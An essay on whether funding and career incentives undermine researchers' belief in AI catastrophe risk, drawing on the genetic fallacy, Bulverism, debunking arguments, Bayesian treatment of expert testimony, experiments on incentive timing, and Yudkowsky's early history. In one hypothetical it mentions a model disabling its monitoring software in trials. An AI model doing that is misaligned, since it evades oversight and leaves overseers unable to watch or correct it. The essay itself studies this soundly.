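Nora may have first heard about AI risk from a novel, or from a man she wanted to impress. How she came across the arguments doesn't make them any worse. Why she still believes them eighteen years later is a question about maintenance rather than origin, so "genetic fallacy" is an odd name for a mistake about it. But "she would lose her job if she changed her mind, so AI is safe" is as bad an argument as "she got the idea from a novel, so AI is safe", and for the same reason.

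People can also commit the fallacy in the believer's favour. Klement imagines a politician who takes a position on gun control because a study shows that she would otherwise lose her seat. It would be wrong to infer that her position is mistaken. If she had given up campaign donations to take it, we might admire her courage, but it would be just as wrong to infer that she was right. Similarly, Daniel Kokotajlo's willingness to lose $2 million in shares shows that he meant what he said about AI, but people sometimes cite such sacrifices as if they also showed that the believer was correct.

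### Bulverism

C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian writer, complained in the 1940s that people had started diagnosing each other instead of refuting each other. He named the habit "Bulverism" after an invented man, Ezekiel Bulver. At age five, Bulver hears his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply that he only says so because he is a man. In the passage that Futility Closet (2023) reprints, Lewis insists that critics should establish that someone has made a mistake before looking for its psychological causes.

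The sceptical post on the effective altruism forum follows Lewis's order by arguing against the belief before explaining why people hold it, but if that argument fails, there is no error to explain. Andreessen also gives reasons for thinking the danger is imaginary. A reader who skips those reasons and remembers only that somebody pays the "doomers" is a Bulverist, and so is a safety researcher who ignores them because Andreessen invests in AI.

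Lewis's rule works well for people who can settle the question themselves, as anyone can with a claim about triangles. But hardly anyone can check whether a system that doesn't exist yet would escape human control, and most people with a view on it rely partly on experts. They can't find out whether the experts are wrong before asking about their motives, because the experts' opinion is much of the evidence they have. It is therefore reasonable for them to ask from the start why the experts believe in the danger.

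### When reasoning from origins is sound

Some inferences from a belief's history to its truth are good. If Klement believes that the cat is on the mat because he saw it there from a few feet away, in daylight and with good eyesight, then it is probably on the mat. The inference is good because people nearly always see correctly in those conditions.

Arguing in the other direction, that a belief's origin shows it to be false, is much harder. Klement's example is the magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions. Believing its answers is a hopeless way to form opinions, but they are still right half the time. To infer that a belief is false, we would need to know that it came from an "anti-reliable" process, one that produces false beliefs more often than true ones. Such processes are rare. Klement suggests teenagers who are determined to believe the opposite of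 whatever their parents believe, and he thinks that even wishful thinking is unreliable rather than anti-reliable.

A belief from a worthless source has an even chance of being right only if the claim was as likely to be true as false. If a Magic 8-Ball convinces someone that her neighbour is a spy, she is almost certainly wrong, because very few neighbours are spies. Learning that a belief has a worthless source returns us to the probability we would have given the claim if we had never heard of the belief. So a critic who proved that money created every belief in AI catastrophe would return us to the probability we gave catastrophe before the believers spoke up. To lower it further, the critic would need a reason to think that donors pay people to worry more when there is less to worry about.

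People sometimes use the existence of a belief as evidence that it is true. In 2002, Klement wrote that he was sure the next summer Olympics would be in Athens but couldn't remember how he knew. He reasoned that, since he doesn't make up facts about the Olympics, he must have got the idea from a newspaper or a similarly reliable source, so it was probably true. People who argue this way look for the best explanation of a belief and infer from that explanation that the belief is true.

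Defenders of AI safety argue that many people who understand AI think it could kill everyone, most likely because they have noticed a real danger. Klement holds that it is fair to answer such an argument with a better explanation of the belief. If someone argues that early Christians would hardly have believed in the events of the Gospels unless something like them had happened, a critic can reply that wishful thinking or pressure to conform explains the belief just as well. The reply shows only that this argument for Christianity fails, not that Christianity is false.

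In the same way, a critic can answer an appeal to worried experts by saying that worrying is their job. The critic must then show that this is the better explanation. It fits Alexander's survey poorly, because most of the researchers surveyed were academics. Giving the same reply to an argument about how AI systems work would be Bulverism.

Klement gives an example that involves an incentive. A mathematician finishes a long proof of a surprising theorem and wonders whether she has really proved it. She reassures herself that her proofs are usually sound. Then somebody reminds her that she wrote this one in a hurry, under pressure to publish. Her record is now weaker evidence that this proof is sound, so she should go through it again, even though the pressure doesn't show that any particular line is wrong.

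### Oxford, Harvard and the worry about upbringing

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for his graduate work. At Oxford he learned to accept the distinction between analytic statements, which are true because of what their words mean ("all bachelors are unmarried"), and synthetic statements, which are true because of how the world is ("some bachelors are tall"). Years later he noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction and those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. He concluded that, in some sense, he accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford. That disturbed him, since having gone to Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

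White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, starts with a less troubling case, his belief that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy. He remembers that the baby's name is Owen, and that memory both explains and supports his belief, whereas Cohen's years at Oxford explain Cohen's belief without supporting it.

Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, asks when learning about such a cause should change someone's mind. The answer can't be "always", because where we grew up and whom we met have influenced nearly everything we believe. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought the answer was "never". On his view, if Cohen's arguments are good, Cohen can count himself lucky that Oxford inclined him towards the truth.

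Vavova answers with an invented experiment. You watch a short video, read some data on whether pets help chronically ill old people, and leave convinced that they do. Then the experimenters write that they had put subliminal cues in half of the videos to make people conclude that pets help. They can't tell you which video you saw. It would be absurd to reply that pets do help, so you must have seen the ordinary video. There is now a 50% chance that you misread the data, and you can't use your opinion about pets to work out which video you saw.

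Vavova's rule is that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief itself or the arguments for it. A stricter rule would require people to revise a belief unless they had independent reason to think they were not mistaken. White distrusts such demands because they lead to scepticism about everything. For example, nobody can prove that they aren't a brain in a vat without relying on some of their beliefs about the world. Vavova agrees that the stricter rule goes too far, and her own rule applies only when there is evidence of an ordinary error.

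White also suspects that the worry about influences like Oxford is really about disagreement, because Cohen was bothered that equally clever people at Harvard thought otherwise. Vavova replies that if a dictator brainwashed everyone into the same opinion, nobody would disagree, but anyone who learned of the brainwashing would still have good reason to doubt that opinion. Similarly, if everyone who studied AI risk came to depend on the same few donors, their agreement would not be reassuring.

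On this account, Cohen was right to worry. He had thought Oxford and Harvard were equally good places to learn philosophy, yet at least one of them was producing students with a false belief. His only reason for thinking it was Harvard was the disputed belief itself. He could have worried less if he had known that the leading Harvard philosopher was a spellbinding teacher and the leading Oxford philosopher a dull one, since Harvard students would then have been more likely to agree with their professor regardless of the arguments.

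Suppose a graduate tosses a coin to choose between jobs at a safety institute and an AI company, and joins the institute. A few years later, he notices that people who joined the institute give high estimates of the danger and people who joined the company give low ones. If he had thought the two places were equally good for learning about AI risk, he is in Cohen's position. He can't dismiss the company's staff for underestimating the danger. He could point out that they own shares in the company, but then he also has to consider how his own salary and friends might bias him.

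How strong a reason Nora has for doubt depends on how often jobs like hers distort judgement, and she doesn't know how often that is. In *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, Yarandi uses the term "gray cases" for those where the worry is real but too weak to justify giving up a belief, and argues that people in them have a practical reason to address it. Nora could read the reassuring papers she skipped, or ask someone with nothing at stake to check how she weighed the ones she read.

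### A debunking argument from origin

A debunking argument aims to show that a belief loses support because the process behind it does not track the truth. Take Leo, another invented researcher, who joins a safety institute in 2022 for the pay and picks up his colleagues' view that the chance of an AI catastrophe is at least 10%. A critic could argue as follows:

1. An incentive caused Leo to form his belief.
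2. The incentive would have caused him to form it whether or not it was true.
3. If something would have caused a person to form a belief whether or not it was true, the person isn't justified in holding it.
4. So Leo isn't justified in holding his belief.

The example stipulates that an incentive caused Leo's belief. But an incentive did not cause the belief in anyone who formed it before there was anything to gain from it. Replying that the belief came first therefore fully answers this argument, provided that the dates support the reply and that admiration and friendship weren't already acting as incentives, as money did later.

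It is hard to say whether the incentive would have produced the belief anyway. Leo has a salary because a donor found the case for AI risk convincing. If the case had been obviously hopeless, there might have been no donor and no institute, and Leo would be working in insurance. So there is some connection between the evidence and his belief, through the donor's judgement. The connection is loose, because the donor may have judged badly and a grant can outlive the reasons for it.

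Another problem, which Klement notes, is that theories that make justification depend on reliable processes have trouble saying how broadly to describe those processes. Leo believed what his employer rewarded him for believing, which sounds unreliable. He also believed what the specialists around him believed, which is how most people learn most of what they know about medicine or engineering. Both descriptions fit what happened at the lunches. Which one matters depends on whether he would have absorbed the opposite view as readily from equally knowledgeable colleagues if it had brought him no reward.

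The weakest step is the claim that such a beginning leaves a person unjustified. That would include even the graduate who joined for the pay and then worked through the arguments until he was convinced. The claim needs an exception for people who have since acquired good support for the belief and now hold it on that basis. With the exception, the step is plausible, but the critic can no longer rely only on what happened in 2022. He also has to find out what Leo has read and thought about since, and whether Leo's belief now rests on it.

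### A debunking argument from maintenance

The other argument applies to Nora, who formed her belief in 2008 with nothing to gain from it. Suppose the critic says that her job now sustains it:

1. An incentive keeps Nora's belief in place, and she would give the belief up without it.
2. The incentive would keep the belief in place even if the evidence turned against it.
3. If a person holds a belief only because of something that would keep it in place whatever the evidence, she isn't justified in holding it.
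4. So Nora isn't justified in holding her belief.

Facts about 2008 can't refute the charge that incentives now sustain Nora's belief. To test that charge, we should ask whether she would give up the belief if she lost what she gains from it but kept her access to the evidence. Leaving a job at an institute could take away both, because the job provides a salary and grateful colleagues but also early access to experiments and a reason to keep reading. If Nora left and her conviction faded because she had stopped following the research, that would no more discredit the belief than an astronomer's fading grasp of sunspots would discredit astronomy.

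It is probably an exaggeration to say that her job would hold the belief in place whatever the evidence. If superintelligent machines had been running the world for thirty years without harming anyone, an institute that still predicted disaster would have trouble paying its staff. An incentive is more likely to protect a belief against moderate evidence, which should lower an estimate from 40% to 8% but which a motivated person can easily explain away. Nearly all the evidence on this subject is moderate, so the critic may not need the stronger claim.

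The remaining step, about justification, applies only to a belief that depends on the thing that would protect it from evidence. Suppose a mother loves her son so much that she would believe him innocent of a murder whatever the evidence, but he was in fact sitting in front of her at the time. She is surely justified in believing in his innocence, but she isn't a counterexample, because she saw him and would believe it even if she didn't love him. The critic claims that Nora's belief does depend on what protects it. This makes the argument from maintenance better than the argument from origin, which needed an exception for people whose reasons had improved. It is also harder to use, because a critic can look up when someone took a job but not what she would believe if the job did nothing for her.

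Neither argument exactly fits the inflation claim, which is about the size of an estimate. If Nora would say 25% without the job and says 40% with it, she may be entirely justified in thinking the risk is serious and unjustified only in adding the last 15 points. Vavova points out that people generally can't correct for an influence unless they know how it has affected them. Nora would have to know both that the job has raised her estimate and roughly by how much.

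### Whether the past matters to justification

Alvin Goldman, who thought that the lawyer with the tarot cards wasn't justified, holds that a justified belief is one that a reliable process produced and preserved. If Sally had learned that broccoli was good for her from a gossip magazine instead of the *New York Times*, and had then forgotten where she read it, her belief wouldn't be justified, even though it would feel the same to her. Other philosophers think that only a person's present state counts, so two people with the same evidence, apparent memories and grounds for their beliefs today are equally justified, whatever the history of those beliefs.

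The disagreement matters to the argument from origin. Suppose that Leo never read the arguments, and that by 2026 he has forgotten that he picked up his view over lunch and has only a confident sense of having looked into it. On Goldman's view, the belief's bad origin still counts against him because he has gained no better basis for it since. On a present-state view, that confident sense might be enough to justify his belief, as long as he has no reason to distrust it.

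Someone who learns that his belief has a suspicious past has a reason to be less confident in it. A present-state theorist can agree, because what the person has learned is now part of his present state. Vavova's rule concerns this sort of evidence, and it works on either view. Goldman and his opponents therefore disagree mainly about people who don't know that their beliefs have a suspicious past. There are probably few such people left in AI safety, since critics have been telling them about it for years.

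The argument from maintenance fits a present-state view well if that view requires people to base their beliefs on their evidence, not merely to have that evidence. On Goldman's view, Nora's belief might seem justified because it began respectably. Memory can preserve a belief's justification for decades, and a salary that did nothing except keep the belief unchanged would preserve a true belief as reliably as memory does.

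But keeping a belief unchanged is not always reliable. Goldman adds a condition, roughly that the person had no other reliable process available that would have led her to drop the belief if she had used it. Suppose a fair reading of the research since 2008 would have changed Nora's mind, and she hasn't read it fairly because of her job. Then her belief fails Goldman's condition and is no longer justified. A belief's history runs up to the present, so even under the theory that puts the most weight on the past, she can't rely on having formed the belief well.

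### How far an outsider should trust an estimate

Most people will never learn whether Nora is justified. They read that an expert puts the risk at 40% and have to decide how much weight to give that estimate. Motives matter most here, because accepting testimony means relying on the speaker's word, so facts about the speaker are relevant. Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* explains that a liar's testimony deserves little credit, but that whether someone is a liar is irrelevant to whether her argument is valid.

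An example with invented numbers shows how much an incentive can weaken expert opinion as evidence. Suppose that the risk from AI is either high or low, and that an outsider starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that it is high. Suppose also that 80% of experts give high estimates when the risk is high, and 20% do when it is low. A high estimate is then four times as likely if the risk is high, so hearing one raises the outsider's odds from 1 to 9 to 4 to 9, which is a probability of about 31%.

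Now suppose that incentives turn half of the estimates that would have been low into high ones. When the risk is high, 20% of experts would have given low estimates, and half of those switch, so 90% give high ones. When the risk is low, 80% would have given low estimates, and half of those switch, so 60% give high ones. A high estimate is now only 1.5 times as likely when the risk is high as when it is low. The outsider's odds rise to 1.5 to 9, or about 14%.

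The same sum for other amounts of distortion gives the following results.

| Share of low estimates that incentives turn into high ones | High estimates if the risk is high | High estimates if the risk is low | Odds multiply by | Outsider's probability after one high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% | 4 | 31% |
| A tenth | 82% | 28% | 2.9 | 25% |
| A quarter | 85% | 40% | 2.1 | 19% |
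| Half | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 14% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 1 | 10% |

Even in the bottom row, where every expert gives a high estimate regardless of the facts, the outsider's estimate stays at 10%. This is Klement's point about the eight-ball. No row of the table supports a critic who argues from the funding of AI safety that the risk must be tiny. But a small amount of distortion has a surprisingly large effect. When incentives change only a tenth of the low estimates, the outsider's estimate rises by 15 points, instead of the 21 it would have risen with an honest expert.

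Low estimates are as strong evidence as they would be without the incentive. When the incentive turns half of them into high estimates, 10% of experts still give a low estimate if the risk is high and 40% do if it is low, the same ratio of one to four as before. So if a researcher at a safety institute says that the danger is small, an outsider should take as much notice as if the incentive didn't exist. At a company where incentives turn high estimates into low ones, the same is true of high estimates, so an engineer there who warns of catastrophe against the interests of her own shareholding deserves full weight.

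The damage comes from not knowing whose estimate the incentive has changed. If every safety researcher added exactly 15 points, outsiders who knew this could subtract 15 points and recover the original estimates. But in the example, outsiders can't tell the experts who would have given a high estimate anyway from those who switched because of the incentive.

More experts can make up for some of the loss. If each high estimate multiplies the odds by 1.5, two raise the outsider's probability to 20% and ten raise it to about 86%. But this assumes the experts reached their estimates independently, and people who learned from one another did not.

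None of these discounts applies to a published argument. If Nora writes down her premises and reasoning, a reader can check each step, and its validity doesn't depend on whether a donor, an AI company or nobody paid her. The charge of motivated reasoning is therefore much more damaging to a survey estimate than to a paper. But a paper can also contain testimony. If Nora reports that a model disabled its monitoring software in 12 of 100 trials, a reader who can rerun the trials needn't care who employs her. Otherwise, the reader has to trust that she counted correctly and didn't leave out a less alarming batch, though a count of trials leaves much less room for wishful thinking than an estimate of 40%.

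## What experiments show about incentives that arrive before or after a judgment

The reply that the belief came first depends on the claim that an incentive has little effect on a belief someone already holds. Economists and psychologists have tested versions of this claim by giving people the same information and the same incentive, and varying which comes first. The participants usually stand to gain only a few dollars, but the experimenters can compare people who differ only in when they learned what they had to gain, which nobody can do in Nora's case.

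### A bonus that comes before or after the evaluation

Gneezy, Saccardo, Serra-Garcia and van Veldhuizen (2020), in *Bribing the Self*, asked participants to advise a client on which of two investments to choose. Advisers earned $1 for recommending the worse one. Some learned about the payment before they evaluated the investments and others afterwards. Everyone knew about it before giving their advice, so advisers in either group could knowingly recommend the worse investment to earn the dollar.

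Over 60% of the advisers who learned about the incentive early recommended the worse investment, against 33% of those who learned about it late. In a second version, the figures were 53% and 25%. In a third, where it was obvious which investment was better, about 30% of each group recommended the worse one.

In the third version, the better investment is obvious, so an adviser who recommends the worse one presumably knows the advice is bad and wants the dollar. In the first two versions, advisers who learned of the dollar late gave the paid advice about as often as advisers did in the third. So learning of the dollar late seems to have led mainly to dishonest advice, while learning of it early also changed what some advisers thought.

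There is some direct evidence that it did. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021), which reviews such experiments, reports that Gneezy's team also asked 900 online workers which investment the client would prefer. Those who had learned of the payment early were 34 percentage points more likely to name the investment they were paid to recommend. The workers were not paid for accuracy, so some may have answered that way to justify their advice, but the gap is very large.

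These results support Nora. Someone who has already judged that one investment is better can't easily stop thinking so when offered a dollar. But the late dollar still affected what people said. Similarly, a job that arrived in 2017 could leave Nora's private estimate at 20% but raise the one she gives journalists, which would make her dishonest rather than self-deceived.

Saccardo and Serra-Garcia, two of the same researchers, later ran a larger experiment with 6,526 participants, some of whom worked in finance or law (*Cognitive Flexibility or Moral Commitment?*, 2020). Advisers recommended one of two urns to a client, who would receive the value of a ball drawn at random from it. Each urn contained five balls. Urn A had three balls worth $2 and two worth nothing. Urn B was equally likely to be good, with four $2 balls, or bad, with two. Advisers saw one ball drawn from urn B before recommending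 an urn.

An honest adviser's recommendation should depend on that ball. If it is worth $2, the chance that B is the good urn rises from 50% to 67%. The client's chance of getting $2 from B is also about 67%, against 60% from A, so B is better. If the ball is worth nothing, the chance that B is the good urn falls to 25%, and the client's chance of getting $2 from B is only 50%, so A is better.

Advisers also received a 15-cent commission for recommending one particular urn, which was sometimes the wrong one. Those who saw the ball before learning which urn carried the commission gave better advice than those who learned about the commission first. When the ball and the commission favoured the same urn, the order didn't affect the advice, so advisers probably weren't just giving more weight to whatever they saw first.

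Saccardo and Serra-Garcia then let advisers choose the order. In the general sample, 58% asked to see the commission first, as did 48% of the professionals. About 40% still did when they could have earned extra money by choosing to see the ball first. But when the researchers reduced what advisers could gain by fooling themselves, only 13% asked for the commission first. Many people therefore seem to sense that the order will affect them and to choose the one that makes it easier to take the money.

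Knowing this didn't keep advisers from giving self-serving advice. The experiment gave them their preferred order only three quarters of the time, to allow a comparison among people who had all asked to see the commission first. Those who did see it first gave more self-serving advice than those who didn't.

Nora resembles both groups of advisers in the urn experiment, so a single date can't place her in one or the other. She made her 2008 judgement before she had a salary to protect, like an adviser who saw the ball before learning about the commission. But she already had the job when she encountered each paper published since 2017, as if she had known about the commission first.

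### Which side to argue in a legal case

An older experiment gave people a side in a dispute instead of a commission. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues, 1995) used a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. Autor (2006) describes the procedure in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*. Participants read 27 pages of testimony, guessed the judge's award, and said what a neutral person would consider a fair settlement. They earned an extra dollar if their guess was within $5,000 of the actual award, which was $30,560.

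Participants then bargained in pairs, one as the motorcyclist and one as the driver, with every $10,000 in the case worth one real dollar. They had half an hour to settle and paid legal fees for every five minutes that passed without agreement. If they didn't settle, the judge's award applied. Some participants learned which side they were on before they read the testimony, and the rest learned only after writing down their guesses.

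Among pairs who knew their sides from the start, the motorcyclist tended to expect a larger award than the driver did. According to Schwardmann and colleagues, in a sample of 94, the gap between the two guesses was about $25,000 larger in those pairs than in pairs who learned their sides late, and the gap between their ideas of a fair settlement was about $26,000 larger. Both differences are nearly as big as the award itself.

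The guesses show that an early incentive distorts judgement. The experiment is often cited as evidence that a late incentive has less effect, but the guesses can't show that, because people in the second group made theirs before they had a side to bias them. The bargaining is better evidence about a late incentive. Everyone had a side and money at stake by then, and the pairs who had learned their sides late still reached agreement more often. Autor reports the researchers' hypothesis that people find it easier to process information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made.

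Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. People who knew their side in advance again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller. The effect on guesses of the judge's award also fell, from 0.93 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the answers vary) in the original to 0.39 in the replication. The effect on judgments of a fair settlement fell from 1.09 to 0.65.

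Hippel and Hoeppner consider the replication a success because its results are largely in the same direction as the original ones. But their statistical analysis compares how well the new data fit the original finding and how well they fit no effect, and it mostly favours no effect. Together, the two experiments make a real effect of about half the original size more likely than either the original figure or zero.

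In the replication, participants who knew their side in advance gave more weight to the legal arguments that favoured it, and this accounted for the whole effect on how often they settled. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) also attributes the bias to selective evaluation of information. If that is right, a person who evaluates information before an incentive arrives is partly protected from its influence, but she has no such protection for information she evaluates afterwards.

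Knowing the general subject well may not stop an assigned role from biasing someone's judgment. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann 2020), 391 law students took part in a mock Supreme Court argument about insider trading. The teacher randomly assigned them to represent the government, represent the defendant or act as judges. When Spamann asked afterwards who would win the real case, over half of the government's lawyers predicted a win for the government, compared with under a fifth of the defendant's lawyers. The judges were in between.

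In most semesters, the students studied the law of insider trading before learning their side, then made their predictions within 40 minutes of learning it. In one semester, they learned their side five days before making their predictions, when they had not yet read the basic cases. Bias was greater in the semesters when students studied the law first, though it should have been smaller if knowing the law protected people from a later incentive.

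This comparison is weaker than the main result because Spamann didn't assign students to semesters at random. The early semester had only 75 students, and their reading included a long extract from the lower court's decision. None of the students had reached a verdict on this particular case before getting a role, so the result doesn't contradict the experiments with advisers. But it is a reason not to overestimate how much Nora's eighteen years of knowing the subject protect her, because she hasn't already judged an experiment that another laboratory published last week.

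### Debaters who already had opinions

People who enter debating competitions already have opinions about politics when the organisers randomly assign them sides. This makes them a closer match for someone who had a view before the incentive arrived than laboratory participants, hardly any of whom come in with an opinion about a motorcycle accident in Texas.

Schwardmann and colleagues surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments. In each round, the debaters heard a motion, such as one regretting the European Union's introduction of free movement, learned which side they would argue, and prepared for 15 minutes. They then answered factual questions related to the motion, such as whether more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen area, where people can cross borders without passport checks, had more disadvantages than advantages for the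 UK. They also estimated each side's chance of winning in the other rooms, and divided money between a neutral charity and one related to the motion.

Before the motions were announced, people who would later argue opposite sides gave the same answers on average to factual questions. The table shows how far apart their answers were once they had sides to argue. Positive numbers mean that each side leaned towards its own position.

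| What the debaters were asked | Gap just before the debate | Gap just after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that a helpful fact is true | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Probability that their side wins in other rooms | 5.9 points | 7.9 points (online tournaments only) |
| Donation to a charity that fits their side | 0.10 of a step on a nine-step scale | 0.20 of a step |

The gap in factual beliefs before the debate was larger than the gap of 4.6 points between debaters whose politics agreed with the motion and those whose politics didn't. So an incentive that had existed for a quarter of an hour influenced these beliefs more than political opinions that the debaters had probably held for years. The donations showed the opposite pattern. Before the debate, the assigned side had no clear effect on them, whereas political agreement moved them by 0.38 of a step. (The assigned side did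 have a clear effect on donations at the two tournaments held in person, where the researchers could supervise the survey more closely.)

One explanation is that the debaters already knew which causes they cared about but had never thought about what percentage of British people disliked Schengen. The new incentive mostly failed to shift their settled judgements, but it influenced those they had to form on the spot, even on a subject they had held opinions about for years. Similarly, Nora's job might not change her general view that AI is dangerous but still affect how she interprets each new result. Her estimate depends on both that view and those interpretations.

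After an hour of hearing the other side, the debaters could name more opposing arguments, but any change in the gaps was too small to distinguish from chance. Raising the prize for an accurate answer from €5 to €50 made no clear difference either. Nora has less reason to be accurate than they did, because nobody will pay her in 2026 for having the right estimate of a catastrophe that may happen decades later.

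Debaters with more than the median years of experience showed less than half as large a gap in factual beliefs as the others, but they were just as biased about which side would win. Estimating the risk of a catastrophe seems closer to predicting the winner, since it requires weighing a whole argument rather than recalling a figure.

Averaged over the three measures, the effects were about a fifth of the typical effect in the earlier laboratory experiments that Schwardmann and colleagues reviewed. The team suggests that journals may publish striking results more readily, and that laboratory researchers may choose topics that leave plenty of room for bias. In either case, the huge differences among Gneezy's advisers are a poor guide to how much a salary would sway a researcher's judgment.

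### After the incentive has gone

The test for the maintenance claim is whether the belief would disappear if the incentive were removed. In experiments where researchers have removed an incentive, its effect has often remained.

Chen and Gesche (2016), in *Persistent bias in advice-giving*, showed advisers three gambles. Option A was so risky that only someone who enjoyed risk should have wanted it, option B was less risky, and option C was the safest. One group could earn a small bonus by recommending A to a client who knew nothing about the odds, and a control group had no bonus. More than half of the group with the bonus recommended A, compared with almost nobody in the control group.

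After the bonus ended, the advisers chose a gamble for themselves, with their own winnings at stake. Just under 10% of the control group chose A, but those who had been offered the bonus were almost three times as likely to choose it. An adviser who had only lied to the first client would have had good reason to pick something safer for herself. Finally, the advisers made a recommendation to a second client, also with no bonus. *Removing Commissions Does not Restore Impartial Advice*, Chen and Gesche's summary for an Oxford law blog, reports that 30% of those who had once been offered the bonus recommended A again, compared with almost none of the others.

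They attribute this to people's wish to see themselves as incorruptible. An adviser who recommends A for a bonus and B without one has shown that she can be bought. If she dislikes that thought, she can avoid it by deciding that A is the better gamble. She then has to choose A for herself, and she recommends it to the next client with a clear conscience.

If this account applies to Nora, leaving the institute wouldn't return her estimate to what it would have been without the job. Suppose the job had raised it from 25% to 40%. Going back to 25% a month after her last pay cheque would look, even to her, like an admission that the salary had caused the increase, so she would be more comfortable continuing to say 40%. While she still has the job, though, the same pride could encourage honesty, because lowering her estimate against her own interests would show that the salary hadn't bought her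 opinion.

Schwardmann and colleagues also found persistence. At the two online tournaments, they asked debaters about the facts again on the second day, after at least one unrelated debate. The gap was still 80% as large as it had been straight after the debate on those facts. The debaters had answered the same questions at the start of the tournament, so anyone who wanted to seem consistent had a reason to return to their original answer.

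Spamann, however, doubts that "motivated reasoning" is the right name for this bias. He cites research by Christoph Engel and Andreas Glöckner, who asked people to sketch the pleadings in a criminal case as interns for the prosecution or the defence. The bias continued after participants had given up the role and no longer had a reason to favour their side. Spamann thinks this fits better with the idea that people working towards a conclusion adjust their view of the evidence until it is coherent, and that this view then persists without anything to maintain it.

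This process doesn't seem to require people to want to be partial. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014) describes a study in which participants investigated a case of university cheating for either the university or the student. They were instructed to be fair and objective, but their judgements still leaned towards the side that had assigned them the work.

The two explanations differ on whether an incentive maintains the belief after the bonus ends. On Chen and Gesche's account, one does, because the adviser wants to protect her good opinion of herself. On Spamann's, the bonus shaped her view of the evidence, but nothing she now gains sustains the belief. On both accounts, her belief differs from what it would have been without the bonus.

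Former advisers in the laboratory also faced less pressure than a public expert does, because no audience was comparing their first recommendation with their second. *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't* (Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa, 2026) presents a mathematical model of repeated advice in which citizens suspect an expert of bias if she keeps giving the same advice, and suspect that she doesn't know much if she revises it. Once she has published an estimate, an expert who fears the second suspicion more has a reason to stick to it, even if nobody has ever paid her.

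The bias created by an assigned role doesn't always persist. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, gave people the roles of union and management in a wage dispute, and found that their ideas of a fair wage were less self-serving after they negotiated than before. Bargaining may have helped where debating didn't because negotiators have to reach a deal with the other side, while debaters only have to beat it.

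Some remedies have worked better than others. In two semesters, Spamann reminded half of his students that they were no longer advocates and should answer as neutral observers, but the reminder had no detectable effect. When Babcock and two colleagues asked participants in the Texas case to list the weaknesses of their own side before bargaining, the bias shrank a great deal. Telling Nora to be objective would probably achieve little, but asking her to write down the best reasons for an estimate of 5% might achieve more.

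### From a single judgement to a career

These experiments give some support to both sides of the argument about AI. People who have already evaluated something are harder to sway with a later incentive, though some will still say whatever is rewarded. An incentive that does sway someone can keep affecting them after it is removed. How far either result applies to a researcher's career is much less certain.

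The stakes are the most obvious difference. Gneezy's advisers could earn a dollar, and Saccardo and Serra-Garcia's 15 cents. Nora's salary, friends and reputation are worth far more, which gives her a stronger reason to fool herself. But she has also spent years on the question, will have to defend her answer to well-informed critics, and may care much more about getting it right than participants care about an experimental task. The experiments don't show which of these differences matters more.

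The time scale also differs. An adviser in the group that learned late had held her opinion for a few minutes when she heard about the dollar, while Nora had held hers for nine years. After that long, Nora's belief might be harder to shift because she has tested it against so many objections. It might also be easier to protect from contrary evidence because she has built so much on it. None of these studies followed anyone for longer than a few days.

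Gneezy's late dollar also rewarded advisers for abandoning what most of them had presumably just concluded, whereas Nora's institute pays her for work that assumes what she already believed. The advisers' resistance shows that people don't readily give up a judgement they have made. In Nora's case, that reluctance and her salary both favour keeping the belief. An experiment closer to her situation would let people reach a conclusion unpaid, start paying them for it, and then show them evidence that it was wrong.

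Such an experiment would also need to run for a long time, because even a tiny bias can build up. Suppose that from 2017 Nora reads one alarming paper and one equally strong reassuring paper a year. Each alarming paper should multiply the odds of catastrophe by 1.5 and each reassuring one divide them by 1.5, so her estimate should stay at 20%. But she is slightly too hard on the reassuring papers and divides by only 1.4.

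Her estimate is 21% after one year and 32% after nine. The job has not changed her 2008 judgement, and it has never moved her estimate by more than about a point and a half in a single year. A psychologist who tested her in any one of those years would probably report that the salary had no effect.

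## What the early record shows about how the belief began

Nora is invented, but several real people worried about AI long before the subject paid well, and some of them left a written record. Anyone who uses that record to answer the critics is relying on an argument with four steps:

1. The belief is on record before the incentive existed.
2. No other incentive was at work at the time.
3. So incentives did not cause the belief.
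4. So incentives do not explain why people hold it now.

### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky has probably done more than anyone to spread the fear of AI catastrophe, but he began by trying to build superintelligent AI as fast as he could. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now MIRI, with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. Brian Atkins funded it.

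At the time, Yudkowsky thought that any superintelligence would work out what was right and do it, so nobody needed to make it safe. He described how he came to doubt this in a series of blog posts in 2008. One of them, *That Tiny Note of Discord*, recalls that in 2000 he wondered what such a machine would do if it turned out that nothing was right or wrong. Some people would presumably still prefer it not to kill them. This looked like a tiny flaw in his theory, but he was a perfectionist and wanted to fix it. He also thought that Atkins would probably rather not die even if life were meaningless, and that Atkins ought not to regret having paid for the work.

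By his own account, Yudkowsky told his main backer in 2001 that making AI safe might be a problem in its own right. The backer had been paying him to go straight to building AI. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) set out how to design a benevolent AI and discussed how its psychology might differ from a human's.

Yudkowsky received funding before he came to believe that AI could be catastrophic. This strengthens the defence against the charge of motivated reasoning, because the funding supported the opposite view. If he had simply believed what his funder rewarded, he would have kept believing that superintelligence would turn out well without special effort.

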